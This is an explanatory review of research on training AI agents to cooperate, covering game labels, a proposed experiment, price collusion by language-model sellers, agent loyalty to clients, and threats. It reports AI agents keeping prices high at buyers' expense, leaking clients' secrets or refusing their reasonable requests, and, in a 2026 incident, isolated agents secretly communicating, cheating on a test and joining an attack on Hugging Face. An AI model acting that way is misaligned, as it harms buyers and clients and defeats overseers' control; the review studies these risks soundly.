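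Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the internal activity of the smallest model. They found that its later layers shifted sharply towards cooperation whenever the original labels were present, but not when the labels were neutral. They could move the probability of cooperating from zero to 92.5% by setting the strength of one pattern of this activity.

The label did not make the larger models cooperate unconditionally. When one played the smallest model, which defected, they soon settled into mutual defection. Asking the larger models to reason step by step also made them cooperate much less, even with the original labels. These are old models, and the effect may be weaker in current ones. Labels can't explain everything, since Affonso found enormous differences in how often newer models cooperated even with neutral labels.

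A good test of a model would change the words while keeping the payoffs the same. Some games would use neutral labels, and others would call the selfish move "Cooperate". A model that still picks the move with the friendly name is responding to the name rather than the payoffs.

During training, a model could earn a high reward by learning to choose whatever sounds cooperative. Someone could then exploit the model by describing a surrender as a partnership. Developers can make this shortcut useless by varying labels and stories so much that only the payoffs and the partner's behaviour predict the reward. GameSmith did something similar with 173 variants that changed how a game was presented but not how it worked. Hsing and colleagues also varied the story, but the payoffs always had the same structure, so their model could have learned to argue for the generous option without checking whether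 that option made sense.

### An experiment that could settle the question

No published study appears to have trained the same model on matched competitive and mixed-motive games and then compared how the two versions handle unfamiliar disputes. Liao and colleagues came close by training one model with competitive, selfish and cooperative rewards, but they studied only one game.

Changing only the reward would keep the two versions closely matched. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, a fight was worth 50 to A and 30 to B, which left room for a deal. If each side's reward is instead what it gets minus what the other gets, a fight is worth 20 to A and −20 to B. A then gains from a deal only if it gets more than 60, and B only if A gets less than 60, so no deal can make both better off than a fight would. The rules, messages and losses from fighting are identical, but only the original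 reward gives both sides a reason to avoid a fight.

The experiment would need at least four copies of one model:

- One trains on the competitive version of many different disputes.
- One trains on the mixed-motive version with ordinary reinforcement learning.
- One trains on the mixed-motive version with a method that encourages reciprocity, such as Advantage Alignment, because ordinary training has often taught greed.
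- One spends the same amount of training on mathematics and other reasoning problems, to show what extra practice does by itself.

The game-playing copies should meet the same range of partners, including honest, stubborn and treacherous ones. The tests should use disputes that differ from the training games in structure as well as in story. If training involved dividing goods, for example, the tests could involve a rising power that cannot promise restraint, or an indivisible prize. Some tests should end with a round in which betrayal goes unpunished. Because the researchers would set each side's true limits, they could count false statements, broken promises, losses to exploiters and fights that a deal would have prevented without relying on an AI judge.

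| Result on unfamiliar disputes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| **Mixed-motive copies fight less than the reasoning copy and lose no more to exploiters** | They learned to avoid conflict |
| **They fight less but lose much more to exploiters** | They learned to give way |
| **All game-playing copies win larger shares but fight as often as the reasoning copy** | Bargaining skill carried over, but restraint did not |
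| **The competitive copy fights more than the reasoning copy** | Competitive training does harm outside its games |
| **No copy differs from the reasoning copy** | The games taught nothing that carried over |

If the reasoning copy got into avoidable fights in 20% of disputes, about 900 disputes per copy would usually be enough to detect a fall to 15%. Differences between training runs are a bigger obstacle. When He and colleagues repeated their main training run, the two models' win rates on new games were 16 percentage points apart after the same number of steps. Researchers would therefore have to repeat each kind of training several times and decide in advance when to stop.

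## Could AI systems that cooperate well with each other harm people?

If training taught AI systems to reach deals even in unfamiliar disputes, the same skills might make them better at threatening people, or let them make deals that harm people who have no say in them. An agent could also avoid conflict by giving away what belongs to its client.

### Skills that also serve threats

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the skills they want to train have other uses. An agent can use its knowledge of a counterpart to choose a threat, and if it has learned to make honest messages believable, it can probably make false ones believable too. The ability to make binding commitments makes both promises and threats more credible.

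They nevertheless hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. Gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They also point to history, in which large cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

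The cancelling argument depends on both sides improving. A company with a well-trained agent will often deal with customers who have a weaker agent or none. In Trust-and-Split, a small model lied to a partner that believed it and had no matching skill to protect itself.

Researchers could also concentrate on skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest trusted mediators, reputation systems, and commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts. The case for contracts is the most convincing, because nobody would willingly sign one that only exposed them to a threat. But requiring consent protects only the people who sign, so two sellers can still agree to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

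Developers probably can't train AI systems to cooperate without also teaching them how to harm others, since punishment often sustains cooperation. People who sign a contract accept a penalty for breaking it, and sanctions kept Diplomacy programs honest by hurting those that cheated. Dafoe and colleagues also suspect that competition between groups is one of the best ways to teach cooperation. If so, an environment that teaches cooperation well may also teach harmful skills. Developers can probably still shift the balance between the two.

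### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Hammond and colleagues use the word collusion for unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The classic example is companies working together to keep prices high at their customers' expense. AI systems might do this without any human intending it, and without exchanging messages.

Suppose two sellers can each make a product for 40 a unit. A buyer would pay up to 100 for one unit and up to 60 for a second. If the sellers compete, the price might fall to 42, and the buyer buys two units. If they both hold out for 95, the buyer buys only one, and the sellers share the profit.

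| | Both sellers together | Buyer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sellers compete, price 42** | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| **Sellers hold out for 95** | 55 | 5 | 60 |

A reward for the sellers' joint surplus therefore favours the high price, although the two sellers and the buyer together lose 20. The sellers' own payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller gets 27.5 on average if both keep the price high and 2 if both compete, while a seller who undercuts the other at 90 gets 50 and leaves the other with nothing. An agent that has learned to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas has learned to keep prices high, and it cannot tell from its own payoffs that a third person pays more as a result.

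Pricing algorithms may already be harming customers by cooperating with each other. Hammond and colleagues write that after German petrol stations began to adopt such algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with some competition. In the two-station markets, margins rose when both stations had adopted the software but not when only one had, which suggests that the algorithms were interacting.

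Language models can reach high prices much faster than older learning algorithms. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not communicate. Their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The researchers ran 21 games with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One prompt mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. The other stressed only profit, and sellers given that prompt earned almost as much as a monopolist who owned both companies would. The researchers later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

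The explanation for the agents' prices matters for any attempt to train agents to avoid conflict. The agents wrote plans for themselves, and 239 sentences in those plans mentioned price wars. An automatic measure of meaning rated 221 of them closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound games to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Sellers can prevent a costly price war through a tacit deal, but buyers depend on that conflict for low prices.

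Some models collude much more than others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested the cheapest models from four developers, set to reason as little as possible, in markets where four sellers all ran the same model. It measured how much of the extra profit from monopoly pricing the sellers captured. Claude Haiku 4.5 sellers captured 79%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT-5 Nano sellers captured none, but this didn't help buyers, because prices drifted above even the monopoly price and drove customers away.

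Mixing models from different developers did not reliably lower prices. Mixed markets as a whole did not differ significantly from single-model markets, though a market with one seller of each kind was less collusive than average. Gemini tended to lead prices up, but it earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which priced slightly below it. An investigator who looked only for the most profitable seller could therefore miss the one that raised the price.

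How a company sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents competing against copies of themselves kept prices high when they set a price every round from a full record that included rivals' prices. Prices moved towards competitive levels when the agents instead worked from summaries of their own profits and only occasionally revised a range of prices to draw from. Bichler and colleagues don't call the high prices "collusion" because of the word's legal meaning, but buyers pay the same either way.

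### When agents put the group first

Agents can also collude against the people running them. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to cheat on the test. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

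Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task "for the good of the 'collective'", as METR puts it. They sometimes had less to lose than this suggests, because agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little of their budget left, and one recruiter argued that its target had no score to lose anyway. Recruiters also applied considerable pressure. Of 533 agents that had already been in the group for at least four hours, over 90% soon joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. One reason was that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers".

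Nobody has shown how the agents acquired that inclination, and METR's investigation did not cover their training. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin suggests three causes: a trained tendency to be agreeable, human writing about solidarity, and training that rewards a group for a shared result. A forum post, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, argues for the third cause, because an agent rewarded only for its own score should not give that score up. This argument is weaker for agents that believed they had already lost their score. If the post is right, though, rewarding agents for joint results could teach them to put the group ahead of their instructions.

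This matters for AI safety because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, several methods for controlling AI systems rely on one system checking or challenging another, and they fail if the two cooperate. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues instead that cooperating AI systems could jointly restrain one that seeks power. That could work if most of the systems were inclined to restrain it. In the 2026 incident, the ability to cooperate helped bad behaviour spread, but the agents involved had mostly come together to cheat, so the incident doesn't show what a better-disposed group would have done.

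### What does an agent owe its client?

Even if no outsider is affected, a person who sends an agent to settle a dispute usually wants a good deal, not just a peaceful one. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares AI agents with human agents, who owe their clients a legal duty of loyalty. An agent that cost its client money by putting its own values above the client's would breach that duty. The paper recommends training AI agents to be loyal except where that would break the law. It applies the same standard to companies. For example, a shopping assistant with hidden instructions to favour certain sellers would not be fully working for its user.

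Models often fail their clients simply because they are too friendly. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* reports that even leading models may reveal a client's private information unprompted and concede as soon as the other side resists. When the small model trained in that study acted as a buyer, it opened below its target price in only 3% of negotiations before training and 78% afterward.

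*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) illustrates the problem with the sale of a used car. The owner asks $15,000, would accept $12,000, and tells their agent to keep that minimum secret. The buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, and the agent reveals it. The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500, and the agent accepts, adding that the owner seems eager to sell.

Li and Shi tested 13 models and found that nine failed their clients in under 20% of trials. Three failed in more than half, mainly because they refused their clients' reasonable requests. Special instructions and further training could reduce leaks or refusals, but reducing one tended to increase the other. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills, so the company has an interest in the problem. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested openly available models in 1,764 scenarios against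 an opponent scripted to exploit weaknesses, and 48% of the models' agreements breached a duty to the client.

Others want agents to care about more than their clients. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* suggests building agents that help strangers and intrinsically want other people to achieve their goals. Anthropic takes a position in between. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe a model that should be very helpful to the people it works for, and to society, without deceiving anyone. When helpfulness and ethics conflict, ethics generally comes first.

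These views conflict less often than one might expect. In the dispute over a prize of 100, a fight was worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Suppose B offers A 55, and A's agent can accept or hold out for 60 and risk a fight. A loyal agent should accept unless it thinks B is more likely than not to give in. Loyalty alone therefore gives the agent a strong reason to avoid fights.

The disagreement becomes serious when B offers less than A's fallback of 50. If B offers 45, a loyal agent refuses, but an agent that gives both sides equal weight accepts, because the deal preserves the whole 100 and a fight would leave only 80. It would accept an offer of 5 for the same reason, so few people would choose it to represent them.

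A sensible compromise would be to treat the client's fallback as a floor that only the client can lower. Some would, for example to keep a good relationship with a neighbour or supplier. The agent could keep its client's limits private but would not lie about them. This compromise still wouldn't protect outsiders, since two loyal agents could agree to charge a buyer 95. That protection has to come from the law or from limits on what an agent will do for any client.

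### Threats against an agent known to give in

If B knows that A's agent would accept 5, B has no reason to offer more. B may even create a danger to win concessions for removing it. In the earlier threat example, the threatener gained 5 if the target gave in and lost 2 by following through. A threatener who has committed to following through therefore gains on average if the target gives in more than about 29% of the time.

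Once a party has made such a threat, the target loses less by giving in, 5 instead of 10. But suppose ten parties are considering threats. If the target is known to give in, all ten will threaten it and it will lose 50. If it is known to refuse, it will lose 10 to each party that carries out a threat anyway and nothing to those it deters. Refusing is therefore the better policy as long as fewer than five of the ten would carry out their threats.

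If threats in a training environment arrive at random and the threatener always follows through, an agent will learn to give in. To learn the value of refusing, it needs opponents that choose their targets based on how those targets have behaved before. A widely sold model could be more vulnerable to threats than a person, because a threatener could buy access to the same model and practise on it until a threat worked.

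Hammond and colleagues warn that advanced AI could make coercion easier to carry out and harder to detect. They also note that commitments can protect against threats, as when a government refuses to negotiate with terrorists. An agent can avoid most conflicts while refusing to give in to threats. Reciprocity helps when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, and surrogate goals could make some threats harmless.

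Threats are hard to tell from ordinary warnings, such as a supplier saying it will sell elsewhere, because both attach a bad consequence to refusal. One possible test is whether the other side would still take the action if doing so could not influence the agent. The supplier would, because it needs a customer, while a blackmailer would gain nothing by it. But this test would also class a strike warning as a threat, since workers would not normally stop work if it had no effect on their employer, and many people consider strikes legitimate. An agent that treated every such warning as blackmail would itself start conflicts.

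### Safeguards in training

One safeguard is to count outsiders' gains and losses in the reward. In the example with two sellers, suppose their reward is their joint profit plus the buyer's gain multiplied by a weight. Competing then scores higher than holding out for 95 if the weight is above about 0.72. But even equal weight would not fully protect the buyer. At a price of 58, the buyer still takes two units and the three still gain 80 in total, so the reward is the same as at 42, even though the buyer is 32 worse off. To prevent this, a designer has to penalise prices above the competitive level directly, which is easy in a simulation with known costs but much harder in a real market.

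Hammond and colleagues also recommend testing agents against varied partners and adversaries. For the problems described here, the tests should include opponents that make threats and search for weaknesses, as well as friendly partners that invite the agent to join in something harmful. The friendly partners are needed because the agents in the 2026 incident were under pressure from their peers, not from an enemy.

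Telling agents not to collude can work, but it may not be enough. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a plain instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down to about $1.03–$1.05, close to cost. Lee describes another 2026 study, in which pairs of models chose how much to sell. Outside enforcement reduced collusion there, but a ban in the prompt did not. Market rules can also help. Hammond and colleagues cite research showing that collusion becomes harder when sellers can change prices only in larger steps.

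Developers should therefore measure collusion separately from cooperation, because a single score for cooperation would count a price-fixing deal as a success. *Colosseum* (2026) sets out to do this for teams of cooperating agents. The tests should use the same prompts, records and mixture of models that the agents will have in use, because each of these changed prices in the experiments. The tests should also include disputes where the same model ought to reach a deal, since a model that never cooperated would pass a test for collusion.
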